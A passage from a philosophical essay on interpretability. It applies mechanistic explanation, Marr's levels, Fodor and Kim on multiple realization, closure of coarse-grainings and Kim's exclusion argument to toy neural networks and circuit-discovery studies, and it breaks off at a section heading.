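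Levels in this sense are local. A receptor is on a lower level than the hippocampus that contains it, but it is neither above nor below a valve in the mouse's heart. They also depend on which behaviour we want to explain, since a part may contribute to one behaviour but not another.

Craver's test for whether something is a working part of a system, called mutual manipulability, has two conditions (Franklin-Hall 2016, *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*). Changing the part can change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does can change the part. Changing the part directly would meet the second condition trivially, so Craver requires changing the input to the whole system instead.

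The first two units in the hand-wired network meet both conditions. Overwriting them can change the answer, and their values change when the first pair differs. A unit that varies with the input but affects nothing fails the first condition. A unit whose value never changes fails the second, even if the network can't work without it. This fits Yavuz's twelve neurons with nearly constant values, which were more like a power supply than a part that computes the answer.

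### Marr's levels are questions

People often confuse mechanistic levels with the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in *Vision* (1982). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates Marr's levels with sorting. The computational level is the task, such as ordering a list of names. The algorithmic level is the procedure, which could be bubble sort or merge sort. The implementation level is what carries out the procedure, such as a program on a laptop or a person with index cards.

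The laptop is not a part of the sorting procedure. Marr's levels are questions about one system, and we can ask them about each of its parts too:

| | What does it compute? | By what steps? | With what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | whether both pairs match or neither does | compare each pair, then compare the results | three layers of units |
| First comparison | whether the first two items differ | take the difference both ways, drop negatives, add | two units and their outgoing weights |
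| First unit | how far item 1 exceeds item 2 | subtract, then replace a negative result with 0 | a computer's arithmetic |

Each row of the table is a mechanistic level, and each column is one of Marr's levels. "It compares the pairs" and "it has three layers of units" can't conflict, because they answer different questions about the same thing. Two descriptions can conflict, and so be rivals, when they answer the same question about the same row.

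Chandaria and colleagues also treat Marr's levels as successive coarse-grainings. One map groups all implementations that run the same algorithm, and another groups all algorithms that compute the same function. Fixing the implementation then fixes the algorithm. This makes the idea of a level precise, but only once someone has chosen the maps. The hand-wired network runs the two-variable algorithm under one map and the search for a lone mismatch under another. Sticker (2026) makes the same point about physics in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, where describing molecules by their temperature means treating many arrangements as equivalent, although the laws of motion don't require that grouping.

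The coarse-graining view also leaves out part of Marr's computational level, where he wanted to explain why a task is the appropriate one for a system to perform. For vision, this meant studying the visible world. No grouping of the hand-wired network's states could explain why anyone wanted the network to match pairs.

### Is a direction a part?

One can point to the parts of a mouse, but the parts that researchers name in a neural network are often directions in activation space, which may involve every neuron in a layer to some degree. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count anything that serves a specific function in the system as a component, including circuits and representations spread over many neurons. Their main case is a group of neurons that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The group spans five early layers and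 about 50,000 parameters, and it arose through training, not design. The researchers who found it then built an artificial version, setting its weights by hand according to their account of how the original works, and the two responded very similarly to the same images. This similarity is much stronger evidence that the group is a real part than a plausible label would be.

By this standard, the direction 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2 in the rotated network is a part, because changing the first input changes the direction's value, and changing that value can change the output.

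The direction behind the interpretability illusion also meets both conditions of mutual manipulability, although the layer normally contributes nothing to the output. In that small network, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and y = 2·h2 + x, and the direction points equally along both units. Changing x changes the value along the direction through h1, and changing that value changes the output through h2. Blocking the direction doesn't expose the problem. If we raise x from 1 to 5 but hold the value along the direction fixed, h1 becomes 3, h2 becomes −2 and the output stays at 1, as it would if x normally affected the output through the direction.

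Mutual manipulability allows this because it is applied to the direction as a whole, even though different units link the direction to the input and to the output. A mechanist could require the same units to provide both links. That would exclude the illusory direction and keep the one in the rotated network, where both units respond to the first input and affect the output. This test would be incomplete, since a direction might combine several units that each respond slightly to the input and slightly affect the output.

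### Whether the standards pick out good explanations

Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanists' standards do little to separate good explanations from bad ones. Her example is a neuron that releases transmitter chemicals when such chemicals reach it. The textbook explanation describes channels that open, sodium that flows in and a change of voltage that travels along the cell. She compares it with three bad explanations, all of them accurate. The first cites a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the process but causes none of it. The second divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The third describes every atom. Mechanists want to exclude these by requiring real causes, proper parts and the right level.

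Her objection to the causal standard matters least for networks. She allows that mechanists may borrow a theory of causation, such as James Woodward's, on which a cause is something we could use to control its effect. But she objects that the borrowed theory, rather than the mechanists' own account, then supplies the standard. Someone judging a description of a network can accept this, because they can detect anything that resembles the vibration by intervening on the network.

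The requirement of proper parts is harder to defend. Craver asks that parts be detectable in several ways, usable to change other things, present under normal conditions and stable in their properties. Quarter-neurons meet all four conditions, and Franklin-Hall shows that they also satisfy mutual manipulability. Changing the input to a quarter-neuron can change what the neuron releases, damaging the quarter can change how the neuron responds, and stimulating the whole neuron changes every quarter.

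The same problem arises in the hand-wired network. We can group the first layer's units into two slices instead of by pairs, with the first and third units in one slice and the second and fourth in the other. The first slice records whether item 1 exceeds item 2 and whether item 3 exceeds item 4. The second records whether item 2 exceeds item 1 and whether item 4 exceeds item 3. The network answers yes if the slices together record a difference in both pairs or in neither. This sliced description passes mutual manipulability and agrees with the network after all 512 swaps. It is compatible with the two-variable algorithm, since a description of the four separate units contains both. But neither is at a higher level than the other, because each slice contains one unit from each pair.

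Mechanists can answer with Herbert Simon's observation that complex systems tend to consist of clusters whose members interact more with one another than with anything outside. On this view, good parts have simple interfaces. The rest of the hand-wired network needs only one yes-or-no value from each pair of units, because it treats 1, 0 and 0, 1 alike, but it needs two such values from each slice. The pairs therefore pass on two values in total and the slices pass on four, and this difference is a fact about the wiring. The pairs have a clear advantage here because the designers built the network around them. In a trained network, where almost everything connects to everything in the next layer, the best way of dividing it into parts may be only slightly better than many others.

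Another reply is to use whatever parts scientists in the field accept. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. This reply helps even less with neural networks, because researchers still disagree about whether to use neurons, directions, features or circuits.

The requirement that an explanation be at the right level has the same difficulty. Many mechanists recommend explaining a behaviour by the parts immediately below it, but one can't do that without knowing what the parts are. Franklin-Hall also asks why one should stop there, since if describing the parts helps, describing the parts inside them ought to help more. Bechtel and his colleague Adele Abrahamsen reply that each step down explains something different. Their reply works well for the hand-wired network. "It compares the pairs" explains why the answer is no, and the two units inside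 a comparison explain why the order of the items makes no difference. But the reply doesn't determine which of these facts someone should want to explain.

Markus Eronen and Angela Potochnik question the notion of levels. Eronen points out that the mechanists' account often doesn't determine whether two things are on the same level, and he prefers to discuss size and part-whole relations separately. Potochnik argues that the different orderings people call levels don't match one another, and that causes operate across them. In the hand-wired network, the first and third units do the same kind of job in the same layer but belong to different comparisons, so a strictly local account doesn't determine whether they share a level.

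Mechanists can accept this, since they claim only that parts lie below their wholes. But then "the algorithm is at a higher level than the neurons" has no general meaning, and one has to specify which neurons are parts of what. Franklin-Hall concludes that mechanistic explanation is "a story half-told", not that it is mistaken.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Whether two circuits conflict is partly an experimental question, which Bayat Makou and colleagues studied using a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and should continue with D. They sorted the words into four bands by how often each appears in the model's training data, and added a control set that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions, for each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4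 billion parameters. Each search tested connections one by one and removed those that hardly affected the output.

The resulting 75 circuits looked specialised. Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so even repeated searches on one band mostly found different connections.

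To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added the further connections found for one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so connections that seemed necessary for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The researchers describe the added connections as unique to one band, but the gain equals the whole gap between the shared core and the full circuit, and elsewhere they report that the unique connections contribute almost nothing. The test probably added everything outside the core. If so, it still shows the important point, that whole circuits transfer between bands.

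Which connections belong to the core depends on how many conditions must share them. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions kept only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model was too poor at the task for a reliable estimate. One would expect this pattern if the model has several routes for some steps and each search keeps whichever happens to score slightly better.

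The study included a positive control to check that its test could detect different mechanisms. The team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorised table, and a cue that indicated which to use. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the other main type of component did the reverse, so the two rules used different parts of the model. The circuit method detected this difference in all six. Overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

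The evidence for a shared mechanism is good but not uniform. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the common-word circuits, and the asymmetry mostly reversed in a second task, subject-verb agreement. They also swapped internal states between frequency bands and found that the model's output followed the new state at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as the 23rd of 24 in one model, where the state may already contain the answer, so it is weak evidence about how the model reached that answer. One real difference between the bands was that the models settled on rare words in later layers than common ones.

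The study covers one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the input. It tracked connections between components, so it would miss specialisation in particular features or word positions. The positive control used models that the team had trained to have two separate routes, and a language model's mechanisms may be harder to tell apart than those routes.

It is also unclear how much of the variety comes from the models and how much from the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a model has several routes. Removing a circuit reduced copying accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to below 0.5% in the rest. A complete spare mechanism outside the circuit would have kept working, so any alternative routes must share essential connections with it.

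### One algorithm in two places

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They reason that different locations imply different internal representations and different causal routes from input to output. This is right in only some cases.

Suppose two units in one layer, u and v, hold the same yes-or-no value, and nothing else in the layer varies. One explanation places the variable in u and another places it in v. We can reach the state where u is yes and v is no either by setting u to yes while v stays at no, or by setting v to no while u stays at yes. For that state, the first explanation predicts the answer for yes and the second predicts the answer for no. If the value affects the answer, the two explanations can't both reach 100% IIA, so they conflict about where the variable is.

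Two units in one layer can both score 100% only if something else in the layer also differs between the runs and changes their effect on the output. In the XOR network where "at least one input is 1" fitted two units equally well, that must have been the remaining unit. Each explanation then correctly predicts the results of its own swaps but omits the remaining unit, which those results depend on.

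A value can also pass from one layer to the next unchanged. Overwriting it in either layer has the same effect on the answer, so both locations score 100%. The two descriptions are compatible because each location holds the value at a different time. The definition that Méloux and colleagues use doesn't distinguish such relays from competing locations, so their totals probably overstate the number of real conflicts. It is hard to say by how much, and relabelling locations would not remove the conflicts between different algorithms.

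Where a value is stored may still matter to someone who otherwise treats the explanations as equivalent. An engineer who wants to erase a value has to know every place that holds it. In the network with the added copy, editing only the original would leave the behaviour unchanged.

### Pluralism and the demand for one answer

Explanatory pluralists, including Potochnik, think that the world is too complicated for any single explanation to cover. Different explanations can serve different purposes or simplify in different ways without conflicting. Méloux and colleagues accept this, and suspect that the wish for one explanation is partly psychological, since people find several competing accounts unsatisfying. They also point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which make the same predictions but appear to describe different basic quantities.

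That example is weaker than it looks. For a single particle of mass m moving in a simple force field, one version uses the velocity v and the other uses the momentum mv, so converting between them only changes the notation. Chemistry provides a harder case. Sticker describes four ways of analysing chemical bonds that can give incompatible accounts of the same molecule even when its quantum state is fully known, and quantum mechanics doesn't determine which is right. But the four can agree about where the electrons are and differ only about which features of the electrons count as a bond. A pluralist can keep all four, as long as nobody claims that one reveals a fact about the electrons that the others miss.

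Under unrestricted pluralism, people could excuse any disagreement as a difference of purpose. Constrained pluralism requires that each explanation pass the tests of its claims and that all accepted explanations can be true together. The two-variable algorithm, the one-variable algorithm and the search for a lone mismatch all qualify as descriptions of the hand-wired network. The two readings of the XOR circuit can't both qualify, even if each is useful to someone, because they imply incompatible effects of changing a unit.

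It is reasonable to demand a single answer to a definite question, such as whether overwriting the unit changes the output. Demanding a single high-level description is much harder to defend, since a network that compares two pairs and then looks for a lone mismatch has done both things. But constrained pluralism also admits the sliced description, which is accurate, passes every swap test and contradicts nothing. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to object to something other than its truth, such as its clumsy rule or the extra values its parts must pass on.

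## Whether the high level follows laws of its own

The sliced description of the hand-wired network passes every swap, but it seems worse than "it compares the pairs". One possible reason is that good high-level variables follow rules of their own, so their current values are enough to work out the next ones. Philosophers have long argued about whether economics and psychology have such rules, and why. Later work on complex systems turned the idea into a test called closure.

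### Fodor on money and physics

Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Millikan (2021) uses this rule in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* to illustrate the simplest way for one science to reduce to another. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, a sour taste indicates hydrogen ions, and chemistry implies that the two together give off carbon dioxide. Each term in the cook's rule matches one chemical term, so a chemical law can replace the rule.

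Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that other sciences probably don't reduce to physics in this way. Suppose a science has the law that S1 situations bring about S2 situations. To reduce that law to physics, physicists would need a physical kind P1 that always accompanies S1, a physical kind P2 that always accompanies S2, and a law that P1 brings about P2. The statements linking S1 to P1 and S2 to P2 are called bridge laws.

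Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covers all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". It would also have to cover every possible kind of money, because a law applies to possible cases as well as actual ones. Philosophers call it multiple realization when one kind of thing can take many physical forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might come from brain states in mammals, electronic states in computers and green slime in extraterrestrials.

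Fodor argues that joining laws with "or" doesn't produce a law. Sunlight on green plants makes carbohydrates, and friction makes heat, but it is not a further law that sunlight on green plants or friction makes carbohydrates or heat. A critic therefore can't defend the long list by saying that, if every item on the list for S1 leads by physical law to some item on the list for S2, "something on the first list brings about something on the second" is a physical law too. Fodor admits that one can count such combinations as laws, but then a science's laws no longer show which kinds it recognises.

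On this account, high-level laws can have exceptions even if physical laws have none. An exception occurs when an item on the first list doesn't lead to any item on the second. In the hand-wired network with the broken unit, for example, the inputs 1 0 and 0 1 both count as "the second pair differs", but only 1 0 still has the right effect. The rule "answer no if only one pair differs" now has exceptions, and the wiring explains them.

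Fodor also argues that special sciences such as economics exist "because of the way the world is put together", and not only because particles are too small to follow. If he is right, a high-level description of a network is useful even to someone who can read every weight, since a list of weights doesn't group together the states that have the same effects.

The argument from multiple realization leaves much of reductionism intact. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every individual occurrence that the special sciences explain from the claim that it can explain their laws. He criticises the common view that multiple realization refutes both. For a network, the first claim is obviously true, because the weights and the input explain each answer.

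### Kim's jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts multiple realization for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He first points out that bridge laws can hold within one type of structure. Pain may have one physical basis in humans and another in reptiles, but an engineer who builds a system with a certain psychology has to give each psychological state a physical state that occurs exactly when the psychological state does. In one network, the map pairs each high-level state with such a physical state. "First pair differs" holds exactly when the first two units are 1 0 or 0 1, regardless of what happens in differently built networks.

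Second, Kim argues that jade is not projectible. A property is projectible if examined cases support conclusions about unexamined ones. As *Nonreductive Physicalism* explains, "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose every piece of jade anyone has examined was green, but all of them were jadeite. These pieces give us no reason to expect nephrite to be green, so they don't support "all jade is green".

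In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Block (1996) gives a medical version in which ibuprofen has helped 50,000 patients with arthritis. Each patient also has the property "arthritis or lupus". If that property were projectible, these cases would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though none of the patients had lupus.

Kim then argues that if, as a matter of natural law, pain always goes with one long list of physical states, either both pain and the list are projectible or neither is. If both are, the list is a legitimate kind and psychology might reduce to physics. If neither is, there are no general laws about pain, only separate ones for humans, reptiles and so on. Kim chooses the second option, which would mean that psychological kinds with many realizations are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes and rejects this conclusion in *Emergence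 Unscathed*.

Fodor (1997), in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*, replied to Kim that pain differs from jade. Jade is just jadeite or nephrite, with nothing uniting the two minerals, whereas pain is a state with a certain role, which different physical states can play. Fodor added that we have evidence that generalisations about pain hold across those physical states. His reply works only if that evidence exists, and he admitted that he couldn't explain why such different physical processes should produce the same regularities. Loewer (2009) took the title of a critical paper, *Why is there anything except physics?*, from Fodor's statement of this puzzle.

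We can test whether a high-level value in a network is like jade. In the broken network, if we study "the second pair differs" using only inputs where that pair is 1 0, the two-variable algorithm predicts every answer correctly. When the pair is 0 1, the algorithm fails every time. In the intact network, the generalisation from 1 0 also holds for 0 1. The inputs held back for a final check should therefore include some where the value arises in a different way.

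### Can training explain it?

One answer to Fodor's puzzle, a version of which the philosopher David Papineau has defended, is that selection makes different realizers behave alike. Octopus eyes and human eyes differ in structure and evolved separately, but both form images because natural selection preserved structures that formed images, however they did it. No similar process acted on jadeite and nephrite. Millikan's related idea of "historical kinds" is that members of a kind can be alike because they share a history.

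Training could play the same part in a network. It changes the weights according to their effect on the error, regardless of how the network produces its answers. If 1 0 and 0 1 require the same answer, training tends to change any weights that treat them differently enough to cause errors. This may be why the trained network in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* moved inputs with the same match values closer together. Evolution works on populations and training usually works on one network, but in both cases the effects of a change determine whether it lasts.

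The explanation has two limits. Training gives different states the same effects only where a difference would have increased the error. If no training example had the second pair 0 1, the broken unit would have caused no errors, so training would not have repaired it. Kim's worry therefore still applies to unusual inputs. Training also rewards only correct answers, not a particular way of reaching them. It can explain why every state that should lead to "yes" does, but it doesn't guarantee that the network has a variable for "first pair matches" along the way.

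### A test with two switches

Fodor asked why high-level laws exist. A more practical question is whether a given grouping of states has any. A coarse-graining is closed if we can predict its next high-level state from the current one, and knowing the low-level details would not improve the prediction. Thermodynamics is the usual example. *Autonomy generalised* quotes Hemmo and Shenker's observation that one can do thermodynamics while assuming that matter is continuous. In *Emergence*, a review covering physics and several other sciences, McKenzie (2025) makes closure the condition for a level to be well defined.

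Consider two independent switches. At each step, A flips with probability 0.1 and B flips with probability 0.3. There are four joint states, and here are four ways to group them into two:

| Grouping | Chance of moving to the other group | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| A on or A off | 0.1 from every state | yes |
| B on or B off | 0.3 from every state | yes |
| A equals B or not | 0.34 from every state | yes |
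| both off or not | 0.37 from "both off"; otherwise 0.27, 0.07 or 0.03 | no |

A and B go from equal to unequal, or back, when exactly one switch flips, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34 whatever the present state. Separating "both off" from the rest works less well, because the chance of entering "both off" depends on which switches are on, and the high-level state "not both off" doesn't specify that. The chance is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if only B is on, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 if only A is on, and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 if both are on.

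Because the present group leaves something out, knowing the past improves predictions. The long-run average chance of entering "both off" from outside is about 0.12. It rises to 0.21 if the switches left "both off" one step ago, because B is then probably the switch that flipped, and B is likely to flip back. Such dependence on the past is a warning sign that a description lacks a variable.

The failure is a matter of degree, which we can measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Someone who knows only whether both switches are off has on average 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the next group, and learning the exact joint state would reduce this by only about 0.05 bits. Whether that is close enough to closure depends on how accurate the predictions have to be.

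Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, and five of these groupings are closed. Three of the five are in the table. The other two are the finest grouping, which keeps all four states apart, and the coarsest, which puts them all together. These two are always closed, because the finest leaves out nothing about the present state and the coarsest has only one group for the system to be in next. Closure is therefore significant only for groupings between these extremes.

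The three intermediate groupings are compatible, since the joint state determines all of them, but closure doesn't settle which variables to use. We can describe the system by A and B, or by A and whether A equals B, because either pair identifies the joint state. A and B flip independently, but A and the equality change together with probability 0.07, rather than the 0.034 expected if they were independent. This independence is a good reason to prefer A and B, but closure doesn't require it.

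If the switches interact, closure rules out more groupings. Suppose B flips with probability 0.3 when A is off but 0.2 when A is on. Then A still follows a law of its own but B does not, and the grouping by A is the only one that remains closed, apart from the two extremes.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) develop closure into a general theory. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the details of the transistors. They propose that a natural system is running something like software if it has a high level that is independent of its lower level in the same way.

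Their main tool is the ε-machine, from computational mechanics. To build one, we group all the histories of a process that lead to the same probabilities for its future. These groups, called causal states, and the transitions between them make up the machine. It makes the best possible predictions with as few states as possible. For switch A, it has two states, on and off, because once we know A's present position, its earlier history doesn't help us predict its future.

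A high-level process has two such machines. We can build its ε-machine from its own history, or we can group the low-level histories by what they imply for the high-level future, which gives what Rosas and colleagues call the υ-machine. They use the two machines to define three forms of closure:

| Form | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | The high-level past predicts the high-level future as well as the low-level past does |
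| Causal | The high level's ε-machine and υ-machine have matching states |
| Computational | Grouping the states of the low level's ε-machine gives the high level's ε-machine |

The first condition is about how much one can predict and the second is about which distinctions the prediction requires, but Rosas and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent. They also prove that both imply computational closure, provided that the high-level state depends only on the present low-level state.

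A system with four states is a counterexample to the converse. From states 1 and 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. We group states 1 and 2 as "heads" and states 3 and 4 as "tails". If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups is a series of fair coin tosses. The high-level ε-machine then has one state, which we can always get by grouping together every state of the low-level machine, so the description is computationally closed. But the low-level details still matter even though the high level looks like noise, because anyone who knows the exact state can predict the next toss with certainty. States 1 and 3 always lead to heads, and 2 and 4 always lead to tails.

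These definitions let us use the high-level past as well as the present state. Suppose a system cycles through a, b, c, d, and we group a with b and c with d. The high-level sequence is then A, A, B, B, repeating. We can't tell what comes next from one A, but we can from the last two letters. The description is therefore informationally closed, although it lacks the stricter property that mathematicians call lumpability, which requires the present state alone to be enough. Rosas and colleagues describe this property as "the exception and not the rule".

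All three definitions concern probabilities, so the word "causal" needs some care. Rosas and colleagues note that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if we observe the whole low-level system. Otherwise it gives only a best guess about those results from the available data. This condition is easier to meet in neural networks, because researchers can record every activation.

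Even in a fully observed system, a part that produces random numbers independent of everything else counts as a closed description, because neither its own past nor the whole system's past helps predict its future. Two identical copies of one process also count as two closed descriptions. To deal with both problems, Rosas and colleagues compare the ε-machines instead of the groupings. The machine for pure noise has a single state, like the machine for the emptiest description, and the copies share one machine. This removes duplicates and empty descriptions, but the three intermediate groupings of the switches still have three different machines.

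### What makes a macrostate objective

Physicists face a similar choice when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of its molecules. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore ask whether such high-level states, or macrostates, are facts about the gas or reflect our ignorance of it. They deny that entropy only measures what we don't know about a system, since becoming ignorant of an ice cube doesn't make it melt. But macrostates can't be purely objective either, because then only one level of description would be correct, and physicists successfully use several.

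Shalizi and Moore's solution starts with the quantities we can observe and want to predict, which is a subjective choice. If these quantities don't suffice to predict their own future, we add distinctions until they do, and remove any that make no difference to the prediction. For example, the position of an object moving at constant velocity doesn't determine its next position, but position and velocity together determine both of their next values. Shalizi and Moore argue that this process leads to a unique coarsest description, and that the system's dynamics determine what it is.

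In the switch example, the grouping we end up with depends on what we first choose to predict. To predict whether A is on, we can stop immediately, because A is already closed. To predict whether both switches are off, we have to keep adding distinctions until we reach all four joint states, because no coarser closed grouping keeps "both off" separate. Each question has a definite answer, but nothing in the switches determines which one we ask. As Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes much the same position on networks when it asks researchers to declare their questions first.

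Shalizi and Moore also suggest a way to rank descriptions that are already closed. They divide the information that the present state gives about the future by the information needed to specify that state. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, they estimate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later, a ratio of 0.87. For the exact state of all the molecules, the ratio is about 0.5, even when predicting only a nanosecond ahead. They say that a high level emerges from a lower one when it has the higher ratio.

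By this measure, A scores 0.53, B 0.12, their equality 0.08 and the full joint state 0.32, so only A emerges. But B is as real a switch as A and differs only in flipping more often. The ratio is higher for variables that change slowly or predictably, which makes it useful for forecasting but a poor guide to which parts a system has.

### Closure layer by layer

In a feedforward network, layers can replace time steps. Each layer has its own map from states to high-level values, and the description is closed if the values at one layer determine those at the next. This is similar to what causal abstraction requires, except that we don't have to propose a particular rule in advance, because closure only requires that some rule connect the chosen values. We can check for closure by replacing a layer's state with another that has the same high-level values and seeing whether the next layer's high-level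 values change.

The hand-wired network is small enough to count every case. With inputs of 0 and 1, each pair of units in the first layer can hold 0 0, 1 0 or 0 1, so the layer has nine possible states. There are 21,147 ways to group them. How many pass depends on what the groups have to predict:

| What the first layer's groups must determine | Groupings that pass | Coarsest one |
|---|---|---|
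| the final answer | 780 | two groups, "yes" and "no" |
| the whole second layer | 60 | four groups, one for each combination of the two match values |

The second row supports the two-variable algorithm. Anyone who wants to predict the second layer using as few distinctions as possible will arrive at the match values, without having thought of them beforehand. The row also counts against the sliced description, which is closed but is the finest of the 60, because the slices separate all nine states, even those with the same effects.

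As the first row shows, we can group the states of every layer in any deterministic network by the answer the network will eventually give, and the result is always closed. It is also the coarsest description that predicts the answer. But it leaves out the whole computation, because it represents the answer as already present in the first layer and passed along unchanged. Explaining how a network works requires more detail than its final answer, and closure doesn't determine how much more.

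A test of closure also has to include everything that later layers receive, because many networks have connections that skip layers. The tiny network used to explain the interpretability illusion has one. In that network, the layer's first unit predicts the output on ordinary inputs, but the prediction fails when someone overwrites the unit.

### What is known about neural networks

Rosas and colleagues apply their theory to one neural network, the Hopfield network, a model of memory from neuroscience. Its neurons are either on (1) or off (−1), and each neuron's next state depends on a weighted sum of all the present states. A formula sets the weights to store chosen patterns, without gradual training. Rosas and colleagues prove that a closed description needs only the network's similarity to each stored pattern, calculated by multiplying each neuron's state by its value in the pattern and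 averaging the products.

Suppose a network of four neurons stores the patterns 1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, −1, 1, −1. The state 1, 1, 1, −1 has a similarity of 0.5 to each pattern. So does the state 1, −1, −1, −1, although the two states differ in two neurons. In both cases, the weighted sums for the four neurons are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the next state has the same probabilities. The similarities follow a law of their own because they contain everything about the present state that affects the next one.

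Rosas and colleagues call this an "objective procedure" for determining when neurons implement a higher-level computation. It is objective once someone has proposed the similarities, but the result depends on the weights, which the formula built from those same patterns. More generally, if a layer passes on only a few weighted sums of its activations, those sums give a closed description of the layer's effect on the next one, whether or not a person can interpret them.

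In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences from random processes whose hidden states the researchers knew. An optimal predictor of such a sequence has to track the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. For a process with three hidden states, these probabilities form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and a linear map from the transformer's activations reproduced that pattern. This suggests that training can lead a network to make the distinctions an optimal predictor needs. But recovering the probabilities from activations doesn't show that the network uses them, or that they form a closed description from layer to layer.

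Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues list ε-machines as a candidate standard for a valid explanation. They also mention a practical version, dynamic causal consistency, which Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues proposed in 2024. Prediction alone did not reliably expose bad descriptions in their tests, so it is safer to check closure by changing low-level details while holding the high-level values fixed.

Size is the main practical obstacle. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the ε-machine of a large system is hard to estimate from data. For a language model, researchers would have to settle for a weaker test, checking how much better the full activations predict the proposed variables' next values than the variables themselves do. If the activations do much better, the description has left out information that helps predict those values. Finding no improvement wouldn't show that the description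 is complete, because the predictor may have been too weak to find what is missing.

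## Whether the high-level variables do causal work

On the input 1 0 0 0, the first two units of the hand-wired network hold 1 and 0. Together with the rest of the layer and the weights, these values determine the output, which is "no". We can calculate that output without mentioning that the first pair differs, so "the first pair differs" may seem to be only a name for what the activations do. Jaegwon Kim developed a similar worry about minds and brains into an argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005).

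### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim was arguing against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical properties without being identical to them. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, set out the premises of the 2005 version. Each has a counterpart for networks:

| Premise | For minds | For the network |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | No mental property is identical to a physical property | "The first pair differs" is not the same property as "the first two units hold 1 and 0" |
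| Supervenience | Mental properties depend on physical ones | Whether the pair differs depends on the activations |
| Physical closure | A physical event with a cause at some time has a physical cause at that time | An activation with a cause in some layer has a cause among that layer's activations |
| Efficacy | Mental events sometimes cause other events | A difference in the first pair sometimes causes the answer |
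| Exclusion | No event has two sufficient causes at one time, unless it is overdetermined | The same |

Physical closure is unrelated to the closure of a coarse-graining. An event is overdetermined if each of two independent causes would have produced it alone, as when two stones hit a window at once.

Suppose the second pair matches. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the difference in the first pair causes the answer "no".
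2. That answer supervenes on an output of 0.01, so the difference has to cause this output.
3. The difference supervenes on the activations 1 and 0, which are enough to produce it and therefore enough to produce whatever it causes. So the activations also cause the output.
4. The difference and the activations are distinct, so the output has two sufficient causes at the same time.
5. They don't overdetermine the output, because the difference is not independent of the activations.
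6. By exclusion, the difference does not cause the output after all, which contradicts step 2.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out that this version doesn't need physical closure. Kim's second version uses closure in place of step 3. Closure implies that the output must have some low-level cause, and that cause excludes the difference.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object mainly to an unstated assumption in step 4. Irreducibility means that two properties are distinct, but exclusion applies to distinct events. Perhaps the first layer taking on its state is a single event that is both a case of the units holding 1 and 0 and a case of the pair differing. The output would then have one cause with two descriptions. They argue that anyone who rules this out from the start has already assumed that nonreductive physicalism is false.

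Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, doubts the exclusion principle itself. Causal models normally use one function to determine each variable, and people dislike models that use two for the same variable, partly because the two could require incompatible values. Miao replies that this possibility is no reason to reject functions that agree. If a high-level description passes every intervention test, its rule and the network's arithmetic agree in the tested cases.

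### Causes below the neurons

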